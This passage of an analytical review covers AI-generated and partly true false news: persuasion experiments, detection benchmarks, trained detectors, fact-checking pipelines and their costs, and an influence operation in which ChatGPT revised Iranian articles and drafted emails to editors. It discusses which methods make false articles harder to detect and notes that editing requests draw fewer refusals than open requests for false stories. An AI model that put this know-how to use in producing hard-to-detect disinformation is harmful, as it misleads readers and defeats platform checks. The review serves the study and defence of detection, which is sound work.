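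Newer systems have a larger lead, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed a UK policy with either an AI or a human persuader who could earn a cash bonus. Randomly chosen laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the AI moved them by 8.2 points more than that. The AI also beat experts. The lead may well be smaller for written articles, because a persuader can answer the other person's objections only in conversation.

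A less persuasive writer can still improve a more persuasive one's draft, perhaps by correcting a local detail or cutting a sentence that exposes the deception. None of these experiments had a skilled person rewrite a current model's draft and then compared how the two versions affected readers' opinions. The evidence supports the view that selection helped GPT-3 mainly by removing failures, and that current models probably produce fewer of them. It gives no good reason to expect routine editing to make text from today's models much more persuasive.

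### What a single reading leaves out

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure, where participants read the text because the survey requires it. Online, most people would scroll past, and an editor's main contribution might be a headline that makes them stop. An experiment that requires everyone to read the article can't detect that benefit.

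These experiments also usually take their final measurement soon after participants read the text. Even *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which UK adults exchanged two to ten turns with a model, mainly compared opinions after a single conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a real campaign can repeat a claim for months in different wording, and suggest that their figures may therefore be too low. But readers may also come across accurate reports or rebuttals, which would weaken the effect. People in their comparison condition had read nothing on the topic, so the experiment did not test how persuasive propaganda is when readers also see competing news.

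Much of this evidence isn't about false news. Bai and colleagues avoided testing misinformation for ethical reasons, the paragraphs in the UK study were sincere opinions, and some of the propaganda claims were debatable rather than plainly false. Whether a smoking ban is a good idea is a matter of opinion, while a reader can look up whether a library reopened on Saturday.

Surveys like these give readers little reason to look up a story's details, and usually no outlet or author to investigate. Moving a story from an invented town to a real one matters mainly to readers who look the town up, so these surveys would measure little of the benefit of that edit.

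## How detectors perform on invented and partly true articles

A program can assess thousands of articles, far more than the few dozen that a survey of readers can cover. MANYFAKE, which Wang and colleagues based on the methods of the Penn State contest, uses this larger scale to compare six kinds of false article, from wholly invented stories to true reports with a few details changed.

The team began with 4,000 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, half true and half false. GPT-5-mini wrote the first drafts in five of the six categories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those in the sixth, which imitate real articles. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then revised every draft by adding invented authorities, background detail or true facts, or by making the style more like a newspaper's. For half of the collection, it revised a single draft up to three times, and for the other half, it wrote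 three revisions and picked the one it rated most convincing. Every category has the same mix of eight topics, so differences in topic can't explain differences between categories.

The table shows the percentage of articles each model labelled false. It covers the half with repeated revisions, which has 565 articles in each category. "Reasoning" is a setting that lets a model work through a question before answering.

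| What the writing model started from | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, no reasoning | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic only | 10.4 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 81.9 | 91.5 |
| A false claim to expand | 29.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 91.7 | 94.7 |
| A real article to imitate | 12.4 | 61.6 | 63.7 | 66.9 | 74.9 |
| A true claim, to put in an invented context | 1.6 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 66.5 | 78.1 |
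| A true claim, to alter in small details | 1.6 | 48.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 66.0 |
| A true claim and the context of another story | 1.8 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 57.5 | 65.8 |

Newer models did far better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 59 of the 565 stories written from a topic alone, while Gemini 3 Flash, released about a year later, caught 517. But Gemini caught only 373 of the articles with small alterations, so these are still harder to detect than fully invented stories.

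In percentage points, the gap between those two categories grew from 9 to 25. That is mostly because GPT-4o caught so little of anything that there was hardly room for a gap. Comparing odds (articles caught divided by articles missed) allows for this:

- GPT-4o: (59 ÷ 506) ÷ (9 ÷ 556) ≈ 7.2
- Gemini 3 Flash: (517 ÷ 48) ÷ (373 ÷ 192) ≈ 5.5

The first figure is imprecise because it is based on only nine caught articles, but there is no sign that the newer model improved more on one kind of article than on the other. The two newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, are now about a year old, so current models probably miss fewer articles, though the gap might well persist.

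Wang and colleagues conclude that advanced models are close to their ceiling at detecting wholly fabricated stories. That holds for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.1 with reasoning missed about a third of the stories written from a topic alone.

### Which steps made articles harder to catch

The stories written from a topic alone are the closest MANYFAKE comes to plain prompting, though Qwen3-4B revised them too. In ten of the eleven model settings the team tested, detectors caught more of the articles that expanded a supplied falsehood than of these stories. This may be because the supplied falsehoods came from published fact-checks, which may have been in the detectors' training data. A model can also reject some of them from general knowledge, such as the claim that the Three Stooges performed at half-time in the first Super Bowl. Neither would help a model reject a new falsehood about last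 week's council meeting.

The benchmark only partly supports the idea that articles from these pipelines are harder to filter. Starting from a true claim made articles much harder to detect, but starting from a known false claim made them easier to detect.

Reasoning helped less consistently than Wang and colleagues' summary suggests. It helped Gemini 3 Flash in every category, but GPT-5.1 caught slightly fewer articles with it than without (62.4% against 63.3% over all six categories). Gemini's largest gains were 11.5 points on invented contexts and 10.8 on small alterations, which doesn't fit the team's claim that reasoning helped mainly with obvious fabrications.

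Partly true articles were harder to detect when they were chosen from several drafts as the most convincing than when they were repeatedly revised. In the three categories that began with a true claim, Gemini with reasoning caught 70.0% of the revised articles and 64.7% of the chosen ones, while GPT-5.1 caught 51.8% and 45.0%. For stories written from a topic or a false claim, Gemini's detection rate was nearly the same for both methods. The selection itself may explain the difference for partly true articles, or the chosen articles may have benefited from fewer rounds of revision by a small model that can introduce mistakes.

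Detection also depended on the kind of revision. Gemini caught fewer articles when Qwen3-4B had added true facts or a more journalistic style than when it had added invented authorities or background detail, and GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that an invented source adds another false statement for the detector to detect. Each kind of revision covers about a quarter of the collection, so these results are much better evidence about added facts than the handful of stories in the contest.

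Both models did best on stories about AI and technology and poorly on stories about public health. GPT-5.1 was also weak on local news, as GPT-4o had been in the contest.

### A benchmark without true articles

MANYFAKE contains no true articles, so it can't measure false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 66% of slightly altered articles. Its MANYFAKE score would be the same whether it wrongly flagged 5% or 40% of true articles. At 5%, a flag multiplies the odds that an article is false by 0.66 ÷ 0.05, or about 13. At 40%, a flag multiplies those odds by less than 2 and is nearly useless.

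Part of the improvement since GPT-4o could therefore come from a greater tendency to label articles false rather than a better ability to tell true from false. That tendency can't be uniform, because Gemini's scores differ by almost 30 points between categories. But a detector might be reacting to how strange a story sounds, and true claims on Snopes often sound strange too, since people seldom ask for ordinary claims to be checked. The team had 2,000 true claims available. If GPT-5-mini had written accurate articles from them and Qwen3-4B had revised those articles in the same four ways, the false-alarm rate would have been easy to measure.

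GPT-4o's detection rate varies widely between tests. In the contest, it caught 63% of the stories that began with a direct request and wrongly flagged about 11% of real news, but it caught only 10.4% of the corresponding stories in MANYFAKE. The stories came from different models, and the two teams may have worded the question differently. Even so, a gap of about 50 points makes it unwise to treat either score as a fixed property of GPT-4o.

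False-alarm rates also vary with the kind of true news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four recent models true articles from the GossipCop collection and asked them to judge the text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2's false-alarm rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment news than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. This is mildly reassuring about Gemini's results on MANYFAKE, but a model with similar false-alarm rates for both kinds of news can still wrongly flag too many articles of each.

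Rewriting the entertainment articles in the style of hard news changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently, so gossipy prose alone does not explain the bias. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as less reliable in general. A one-sentence instruction to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved DeepSeek's false alarms without a detectable loss in the share of false articles it caught, but it did little for GPT-5.2. Results from a single prompt wording, such as MANYFAKE's, therefore need some caution.

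### Labels that depend on how the articles were made

Wang and colleagues labeled each article false based on how it was produced, and did not check the finished articles claim by claim. Two researchers did review 480 first drafts. They found 18 that they could not confirm as true or false, in addition to the refusals, disclaimers and corrected falsehoods that the team later filtered out. After the filtering, 96% of the sample passed.

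But the researchers made this check before Qwen3-4B revised the drafts. The checks on the finished articles covered only length, sentence length, readability and repetition. Nobody confirmed that the falsehood had survived the revisions, which sometimes added true facts. This gap is worth taking seriously because the audit found that 114 of 150 supposedly misleading texts were true.

The risk seems greatest for true claims paired with the context of another story. The team found each context by searching the collection for one on a closely related subject. For example, a model asked to combine the Ashcombe library's reopening with a report about a lease dispute at a different library might falsely write that the dispute had closed Ashcombe. It might also mention the other library as a separate case, and then the article could be entirely accurate.

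Mislabelling could explain the whole gap between categories only if there were a great deal of it. Gemini 3 Flash missed 34.0% of the articles with small alterations and 8.5% of the stories written from a topic alone. Suppose that it really misses 8.5% of false articles of both kinds and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The share *t* of altered articles that would have to be true is then given by

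0.340 = 0.085(1 − *t*) + 0.90*t*,

so *t* ≈ 0.31. Nearly a third of the category would have to be mislabelled, which is hard to reconcile with the review of first drafts. Some of the gap may come from bad labels, but probably not most of it.

The last step in producing MANYFAKE's articles was a rule-based clean-up that stands in for a human editor. It removed notes, labels and statements that a story was fictional, but did not change the narrative. Such rules cannot replace a fake name or an unlikely place, so detectors' scores on MANYFAKE do not measure what human editing adds.

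### A benchmark with true and undecidable claims

Detectors tested on MANYFAKE must also choose between true and false, even when the text alone can't show which is correct. If a report says that the Ashcombe children's room has fifty new seats when it has forty, nobody can tell from the text that the number is wrong.

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) let detectors label claims as true, false or ambiguous. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them, split roughly equally among the three labels. People then checked the claims. The detector also receives evidence with a cut-off date three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. The best of 22 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 72.4%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

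One version of the test rewards a model for recognising that it lacks evidence. This is useful to measure, but the earliest cut-off makes it too easy. With only the evidence available three days before the event, "ambiguous" is the right answer for 3,698 of the claims, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84%. The later cut-offs are more informative because the three labels are nearly equal in number.

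Xu and colleagues also test for memorised answers by replacing the names in a claim and its evidence with fictional ones. If a model's verdict changes when only the names do, it was probably relying on memorised answers. The same test would help with MANYFAKE, whose claims come from a public website. LiveFact can't replace MANYFAKE, though, because it tests models on single claims and not on falsehoods inside mostly accurate articles.

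### Earlier tests of untrained detectors

The detectors in MANYFAKE are general-purpose models not trained specifically to spot false news. Chen and Shu tested the same approach in 2023 with much weaker models. GPT-4 caught 48.6% of human-written false political stories but only 22.0% of the articles that ChatGPT had expanded from their opening sentences. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, these figures rose to 62.6% and 41.6%. Chen and Shu's collection has no machine-written true articles either, so the rise could reflect better detection or just a greater tendency to label articles false.

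One of its categories consists of true reports that a model altered to introduce one of six kinds of error. The ten human judges caught an average of 34.3% of these articles, compared with 21.8% of the articles from plain prompting, and nine of the ten did better on the altered reports. Starting from a true report therefore did not make the falsehood harder for these readers to spot. The comparison is loose, because the articles covered different subjects and one of the six kinds of error was total fabrication, which leaves little truth in the article.

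### What a trained detector learns

A platform can instead train a smaller detector on labelled articles. How well it works then depends heavily on who wrote them. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* compares detectors trained on different mixtures of celebrity news. The false machine-written articles retold false stories, and the true ones were paraphrases of accurate reports. These are the error rates for a large RoBERTa model:

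| Training articles | False alarms, human-written | False alarms, machine-written | Misses, human-written | Misses, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written by people | 16% | 20% | 22% | 15% |
| True ones by people, a third of false ones by machine | 23% | 78% | 20% | 0.4% |
| True ones by people, all false ones by machine | 2% | 80% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Equal numbers of all four kinds | 33% | 13% | 16% | 0.7% |

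The detectors in the second and third rows did very well on machine-written false articles, but they also flagged about four in five accurate articles that a machine had paraphrased. Su and colleagues had found the same bias.

The first row is more surprising because a detector that had never seen machine writing still caught 85% of the machine-written false articles, even though the miss rate in the invented-event collection was 77.93%. These articles were easier to detect because they retold familiar kinds of falsehoods and did not put real details into invented events. But the result also fits the view that the earlier miss rate was high largely because every true report in that collection came from Reuters.

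The study recommends training on human-written articles alone when the detector will judge similar news, and adding machine-written ones when it will judge other kinds of news. On human-written true articles about politics, however, the detector trained on the mixture (last row) did worse, wrongly flagging 78% of them, compared with 69% for the detector in the first row. The study favours the mixture because its accuracy fell by less from celebrity to political news, but its accuracy on human-written true articles was already lower on celebrity news. The mixture led to fewer errors on the other three kinds of political article.

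None of these detectors was tested separately on partly true articles. The study treats every article as either real or fake, and it leaves texts written jointly by people and machines to future work.

### Changes of style

Detectors can also misclassify articles because of their writing style. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite false test articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the tabloid *National Enquirer*. Among the 13 detectors tested, the largest drop in F1 score was 38.3 points, for a Llama 2 model that had not been trained for the task, on a collection of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. A trained RoBERTa detector fell from 82.1 to 52.5 on that collection, close to guessing, but only from 74.1 to 71.0 on celebrity news.

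These drops probably overstate what a propagandist could achieve. The test restyled false articles and also rewrote honest newspapers' articles in a tabloid style, but a propagandist can change only their own articles.

The team's remedy, SheepDog, is a detector trained on restyled copies. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational tone. Training penalises the detector for misclassifying the original and for classifying the copies differently from it. Training also teaches the detector to identify what is wrong with a false article, such as a lack of credible sources.

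SheepDog scored 85.6 on the restyled articles where RoBERTa had scored 52.5. Without the restyled copies, its score fell to 53.3, while removing the third part lowered it by less than one point. Nearly all of the benefit on that collection therefore came from training the detector on articles whose style changed while the facts stayed the same. Training on MegaFake teaches the opposite, because that dataset labels a true story as false once a model has made it sensational.

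Wu and colleagues did not test partly true articles. They tried to keep the content intact when rewriting articles, so SheepDog may be no better than other detectors at identifying a changed date or cause.

### New generators

A detector may also need retraining whenever a new model starts producing false news, and retraining may make it less accurate on older material. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Catching Chameleons*, trained detectors on human-written disinformation and then, in turn, on articles by Vicuna, Llama 2 and ChatGPT. They measured this loss of accuracy, called forgetting, as the difference between a detector's best accuracy on an earlier set and its accuracy on that set after the final round of training, averaged over the earlier sets.

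The detection method DELD leaves the underlying language model unchanged. For each source of disinformation, it learns a short series of numbers that goes in front of every article and adjusts how the model processes it. Earlier series stay fixed when DELD adds new ones. With BERT as the underlying model, average accuracy after all four rounds of training was 85.2%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary retraining.

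DELD did not remove the problem entirely. On human-written articles, it reached 93.6% when trained on them alone, but 82.7% after the whole sequence.

Some of the comparison figures can't be right. The study reports that GPT-4 Turbo, without task-specific training, was 10.26% accurate on a set with equal numbers of true and false human-written articles. Reversing all its answers would make it nearly 90% accurate. Either the labels were swapped or the figure is the share of false articles caught, the measure used by Chen and Shu, who supplied the machine-written disinformation. The study therefore provides little support for the claim that general-purpose models perform poorly at this task.

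That collection included no machine-written true articles. If people wrote the true articles that Jiang and colleagues added, a detector could do well on the three machine-written sets just by recognising machine writing. The study gives no separate result for mixed-truth articles.

### Fingerprints in word choice

Wang and colleagues, a different team from MANYFAKE's, built the detector that exploits how predictable false articles are to a model told to write fake news. For an article of *N* words or word fragments, the average surprise is

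−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ*),

where *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives to each one after reading those before it.

To sharpen the difference between true and false articles, the detector first picks the ten sentences that, when removed one at a time, most change the odds of a "false" verdict. It then passes the word probabilities in those sentences to a small classifier. On celebrity news written entirely by GPT-3.5, it was 93.7% accurate, compared with 90.8% for SheepDog. On news by three other models, it was 91.6% to 94.8% accurate after training on each model's news.

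These tests are fairer than many because machines wrote both the true and the false articles, so the detector could not succeed by spotting machine authorship. But the machines based the false articles on summaries of false stories and the true ones on accurate reports. The tests therefore do not measure how well the detector works when most of an article is true.

The team also reports results on "human–LLM mixed" news, meaning a collection with some human-written and some machine-written articles, not articles that each mix truth and falsehood. However, the machine-written false articles in this collection, VLPFN, began as true health reports and often kept many of their details. VLPFN is therefore the closest these studies of trained detectors come to a test on partly true articles. Accuracy there was 89.0%, and the difference in predictability was also less reliable, reaching statistical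 significance in 63% of the pairs of true and false articles, compared with 72% for celebrity news. The retained true details may weaken the difference in predictability, but the two collections also differ in subject and in who wrote the true articles.

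## Why different filters lose their signal, and what checking costs

An article can pass through several filters before anyone reads it, and each relies on a different signal. The first is the writing model's refusal, but an ordinary editing request gives a model less reason to refuse than an open request for a false story. Model providers can also investigate the accounts that send these requests, while a platform or a reader can examine only the article.

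### Machine-text detectors and mixed authorship

The simplest machine-text detectors average a score over all the words of a text, such as how improbable each word is under a language model. If people wrote a share *h* of the words, the gap between the text's average and that of human writing is 1 − *h* times what it would be for fully machine-written text. Chance variation in the average falls only with the square root of the text's length. If a model wrote just a quarter of an article, the detector would therefore need roughly 16 times as much text to be as reliable as on a fully machine-written one, and few news articles are that long.

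In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on mixed text, using news, academic abstracts, stories and reviews by four models from 2023. They made some of the mixed texts by replacing a quarter of a machine-written text with human sentences chosen at random, and others by combining sentences from several models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so guessing scores 50%. Eleven detectors that rely on word statistics averaged 77.67% on unmixed text and 59.50% on mixed text. Four detectors trained on labelled examples fell only from 99.40% to 98.34%.

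Dilution explains only part of the drop. A detector based on average surprise scored 89.25% on unmixed text. If its scores follow a bell curve, shrinking the gap by a quarter should have left it at about 82%, but it fell to 63.70%. A likely reason is that randomly mixed sentences don't follow from one another, which makes the whole text more surprising. A human editor's additions would fit better, so the test may overstate how much editing weakens these detectors.

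It may also make trained detectors look more reliable than they are, because they were trained on similar mixtures. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which covers Chinese text, found that human–AI collaboration lowered the average AUROC of trained detectors by 13.3% and of untrained ones by 11.1%.

One response is to work out which parts a person wrote and which a model wrote. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an attempt to do this on 1,445 texts that people had written with a model. The best system reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In almost half of the texts, runs of sentences by a single author averaged three sentences or fewer, which gives a detector very little to measure. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate a model's edits word by word.

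Even knowing exactly which passages a model wrote would not show which statements are false, since a person can add a falsehood by hand and a reporter can have a model tidy an accurate article. Stylistic editing alone can also mislead detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing and found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores for machine authorship and lowered others'.

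### Claim selection, retrieval and verdict

Fact-checking directly tests whether claims are true. *D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026) describes the usual automated process as three steps: extract a claim, retrieve evidence about it and reach a verdict. An article that mixes true and false claims can cause problems at each step.

A checker rarely has time for every claim, so it has to choose which to check. According to *ContextClaim* (2026), the most widely studied method ranks claims by how important they seem to the public. In an article that mixes true and false claims, the important ones may be true. A system that confirms the Ashcombe library has reopened but doesn't check the date will clear the altered report.

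Extraction can also remove context. "It reopened on Saturday after seven months of repairs" could be true of one library and false of another. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict.

The checker then has to retrieve evidence that bears on the altered detail. A search for the Ashcombe story will mostly return text that agrees with it, and a careless checker will count that as support. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn that retrieval-based checkers often treat a whole post as one coarse claim and overlook small edits. In their preliminary tests on posts with an image and a caption, such a checker never rejected an unaltered post but had trouble detecting subtle changes. They therefore send the posts it doesn't reject to a second program trained to spot local manipulation.

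*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds mixed evidence for splitting an article into small claims and checking them all, because splitting introduces its own errors. It reports much better results for arithmetic. One system that compared financial claims with filed accounts accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### One false sentence in twenty

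Suppose a checker catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It reads 20-sentence articles, and its errors are independent.

| | All 20 sentences false | One false | None false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flags | 18 | 1.85 | 1.0 |
| Articles with at least one flag | nearly 100% | 96% | 64% |
| Articles with at least two flags | nearly 100% | 58% | 26% |

Wholly false articles are easy to recognise, because a threshold of ten flags would catch nearly all of them and almost no true ones. But an article with one false sentence gets, on average, less than one flag more than an article with none.

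If a platform acts on a single flag, it catches 1 − 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 96% of the articles with one falsehood, but also 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of the true ones. Suppose that one article in 100 contains a falsehood of this kind and the other 99 are true. The share of flagged articles that contain a falsehood is then

(0.01 × 0.96) ÷ (0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.64) ≈ 1.5%.

Requiring two flags raises the share only to about 2.2%, and the checker then misses 42% of the articles it should catch. A far better checker that wrongly flagged only one true sentence in 200 would raise the share to about 9% if a single flag were enough to act on.

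The flags still save work. Among 10,000 such articles, the checker would flag about 10,000 of the 200,000 sentences, and a person who examined only those would find 90 of the 100 falsehoods. But only about one flag in 112 would be right, which is discouraging for anyone reviewing them.

The 64% figure depends on the assumption that false alarms are independent. A real checker's false alarms probably cluster in articles on obscure subjects, where evidence is scarce. The same number of false alarms would then fall on fewer articles, and the figure would be lower.

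Some checkers may have a false-alarm rate above the assumed 5%. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were. At one threshold, it caught 92% of the false or mostly false claims but also flagged 48% of the true or mostly true ones. Fact-checkers had thought these claims worth investigating, so a typical sentence in a news report should cause fewer false alarms.

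### True statements that mislead

A sentence checker can also judge every sentence correctly and still clear a misleading article. Suppose a report says: "About 200 people gathered at Ashcombe town library on Saturday 9 May. The building had been closed for seven months." Both sentences are true, but they suggest a protest because the report omits the library's reopening. The article contains no false statement, so it is not a mixed-truth article.

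Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, call such claims half-truths, meaning accurate statements that leave out something that would make their implied conclusion much less plausible. Their example is a politician who boasts of the lowest unemployment in half a century but doesn't mention that most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work. They collected about 15,000 claims from PolitiFact, whose ratings take missing context into account.

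Their system, TRACER, separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out. It then infers what the claim is meant to make people believe, works out what must be true for that conclusion to hold, and looks for omitted evidence that bears on it. Adding these steps to an existing fact-checker raised the share of half-truths it recognised from 37.9% to 66.8%. Precision also rose slightly, from 53.7% to 55.3%, so the gain didn't come from labelling claims half-true indiscriminately. Nearly half of the claims it labelled half-true still belonged in another category.

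The improved system was also poor at recognising claims that were both true and complete, with an F1 of 0.47. That score is based on just 93 claims, but it suggests a risk of false alarms. Every honest report leaves something out, so a checker that looks for omissions will always find some.

These tests also used evidence that PolitiFact's journalists had already gathered. A follow-up, *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also tested a system that had to search nearly 42,000 documents for evidence. One model then argued for the claim, another looked for missing context and a third judged the debate. With the evidence supplied, the system's F1 was 0.61 for half-truths and 0.92 for false claims. When it had to search, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.88. Part of the gap between half-truths and false claims arises because false claims were almost four times as common in the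 test, and F1 tends to be lower for rarer classes. On a second collection, which labels cherry-picked claims separately, the system scored only 0.24 on that class.

Omission can also mislead readers who never open the article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that are accurate but misleading without the context in the full story. A fact-checker who reads the full story would find nothing wrong with it.

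### Varied wording and contaminated evidence

Rewriting might also mislead a checker by changing how a story looks or which evidence a search returns. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on DriftBench, a collection of 16,000 news image-caption pairs. Three systems were general-purpose models and three were specialised checkers, and all received search results. The original false items combined a real image with a real caption from a different story.

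Rewording the captions of real items with GPT-4o raised the false-alarm rate by only 5.5 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than two points for the others, while replacing the photograph with an AI-generated variant raised it by about 10 to 40 points. The paper's headline result, an average fall of 14.8% in F1, therefore mostly reflects the image changes and is weak evidence about rewritten articles. Some of the false alarms on images are debatable, since a news item illustrated with a synthetic version of a photograph is not entirely real.

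The specialised checkers did worst on items that paired an invented caption with a matching generated image. They caught 18% to 26% of these, compared with about two thirds or more of the original false items. Because the caption and image agreed, the checkers had to rely on search results, and a search may find nothing about an event that never happened.

Li and colleagues then added misleading passages written by GPT-4o to the search results. The accuracies in the paper's main text for this test appear to repeat those of the image test, but an appendix gives separate figures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 27 points, and three of the six systems ended up below 50%, worse than guessing. GPT-4o-mini had cleared 35.7% of the real items that came with a machine-made image, but now cleared only 3.3%. Contaminated evidence can therefore discredit true reports as well as protect false ones. The test does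 not measure how often false passages reach search results in practice.

### What an agent's check costs

Checking also takes money and time. *VEX-Bench*, by a different team from the one behind the sentence-replacing system, measured how much machine-written falsehoods burden fact-checkers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for articles on 60 topics, using seven methods from earlier research. Half of the requests were for an invented story, and half were for a factual article rewritten to mislead.

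The paper's count of 5,880 articles is actually the number of requests (7 × 7 × 60 × 2). At the refusal rates it reports, about 3,900 of those requests produced an article. Models refused plain, open requests most often, turning down 68% of those for an invented story and 85% of those for a misleading rewrite, so a real source article does not by itself make a model more likely to comply.

GPT-5.2 rated each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how checkable its claims were, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much effort checking it would take. The overall score is

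VEX = SR × NR × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅) ÷ 5,

where SR is the share of requests that produced output in the required format, NR is the share that the model did not refuse, and the D's are the five ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

This score depends more on refusals than on how hard an article is to check. NR is never higher than SR for any method, which suggests that refusals usually lower both and so count twice. The invented articles with the highest average rating (0.76) came from a method whose requests models refused more than half the time, and it scored only 0.28 overall. The separate ratings are more useful for comparing invented and rewritten articles. These are simple averages over the seven methods:

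| | Invented | Rewritten | Methods with a higher figure for rewritten articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effort of checking (out of 100) | 58 | 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Credible-looking sources (out of 100) | 68 | 74 | 6 of 7 |
| Resemblance to journalism (out of 100) | 65 | 66 | 4 of 7 |
| Claims that checked out | 26% | 63% | 7 of 7 |

The results suggest that rewritten articles are easier to clear by mistake, but not that they take more effort to check. A fact-checking agent, a program that searches the web to verify claims, could support far more of what the rewritten articles said, up to 83% with one method. It supported about 96% of the claims in the genuine source articles, leaving about 4% unconfirmed even in real news. That is close to the 5% in the example above, although an unconfirmed claim is not quite the same as one flagged as false.

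GPT-5.2 rated the effort of checking from its impression of the text alone, and so did the two people whose ratings the team used to calibrate the model. Nobody measured how long it took to find the falsehood. An article whose claims are mostly easy to confirm looks quick to check, but a checker may have to confirm nearly all of them before reaching the false one.

Most of the real names in invented articles belonged to well-known institutions, while the people quoted and the contact details were largely made up. Looking up the quoted expert is therefore a sensible early check.

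Checking an article with the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost an average of 17.86 US cents, about two thirds of it for web searches. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents. Checking cost 3.6 times as much as writing for the most expensive writing model and 169 times as much for the cheapest. The ratio varied mostly because the cost of writing differed more than thirtyfold between models, while the cost of checking stayed between 15 and 22 cents. Huang and colleagues report costs by model and method but not separately for invented and rewritten articles, so the ratios don't show which kind is more expensive to check.

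Eighteen cents is a small amount to pay to check one article, but a platform doesn't know in advance which articles are false, so it has to pay to check the true ones too. If one article in 100 contains a falsehood and true articles cost the same to check, the platform would spend about $18 for each false article, even if the agent never made a mistake. Human review of the articles the agent flags would add to that, and would probably cost more than the agent.

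### Comparing an article with its source

Someone who rewrites a real report runs the risk that the original is still online. Readers who find the Ashcombe paper's report can compare the two versions and will notice 16 May at once. They then have only one or two differences to explain, instead of 20 sentences to judge. They can also see what was left out. An invented event has no original to compare, and the absence of other coverage is weak evidence that a small local event didn't happen, since only one reporter might have attended.

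Checking a story against its source is probably the best available defence against lightly altered news. People who could search Google did very well on the altered NBC News stories. Huang and colleagues found that only direct comparison could catch the rewrites closest to their sources.

Comparing an article with its original works only if the checker can find the original, which may be behind a paywall or offline, and an article that blends several reports has several originals. A difference also doesn't show which version is right. Newspapers routinely rewrite agency reports, correct them and add new information, so an honest follow-up might say 16 May because the council had postponed the opening. The comparison shows the checker that the date needs checking, but the checker still has to establish the correct one.

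Comparing facts one at a time can fail even when the checker has the source. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a different order, which changed the apparent causes of events. For example, if the Ashcombe report put the children's room before the repairs, readers might think installing the seats had damaged the roof.

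The researchers gave several checkers the source text and measured how often each rated an accurate summary above a reordered one. A method that split the text into single facts scored 50.45%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which judged each text as a whole, scored highest, at 64.23%. Larger and newer models might well do better, and news reports have simpler plots than novels. Zheng and colleagues also built a checker that compares the order of events as well as the facts, and it beat the existing fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%.

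## What investigations of real influence operations show

Between July 2025 and October 2026, operators in Iran placed almost 100 articles with online publications under the names of invented authors. A fact-checker might have found little to correct in many of them, because the events they described were real. OpenAI disclosed the case on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, one of a series of reports on influence operations, in which people hide their identity or aims while trying to sway public opinion.

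### Invented authors, real events

OpenAI called the operation "Bogus Bylines" after its seven fictitious journalists, most of them supposedly American. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that the operators gave ChatGPT English drafts and asked how well each met a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could approve, and then wrote a covering email to the editor.

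In this operation, the model did much of the editing, whereas in most laboratory pipelines a model writes the article and a person may edit it. It is less clear who wrote the first drafts. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) also describes ChatGPT as checking and revising articles, but Syzov's Ukrainian summary of a *Washington Post* report (2026) calls the articles AI-generated.

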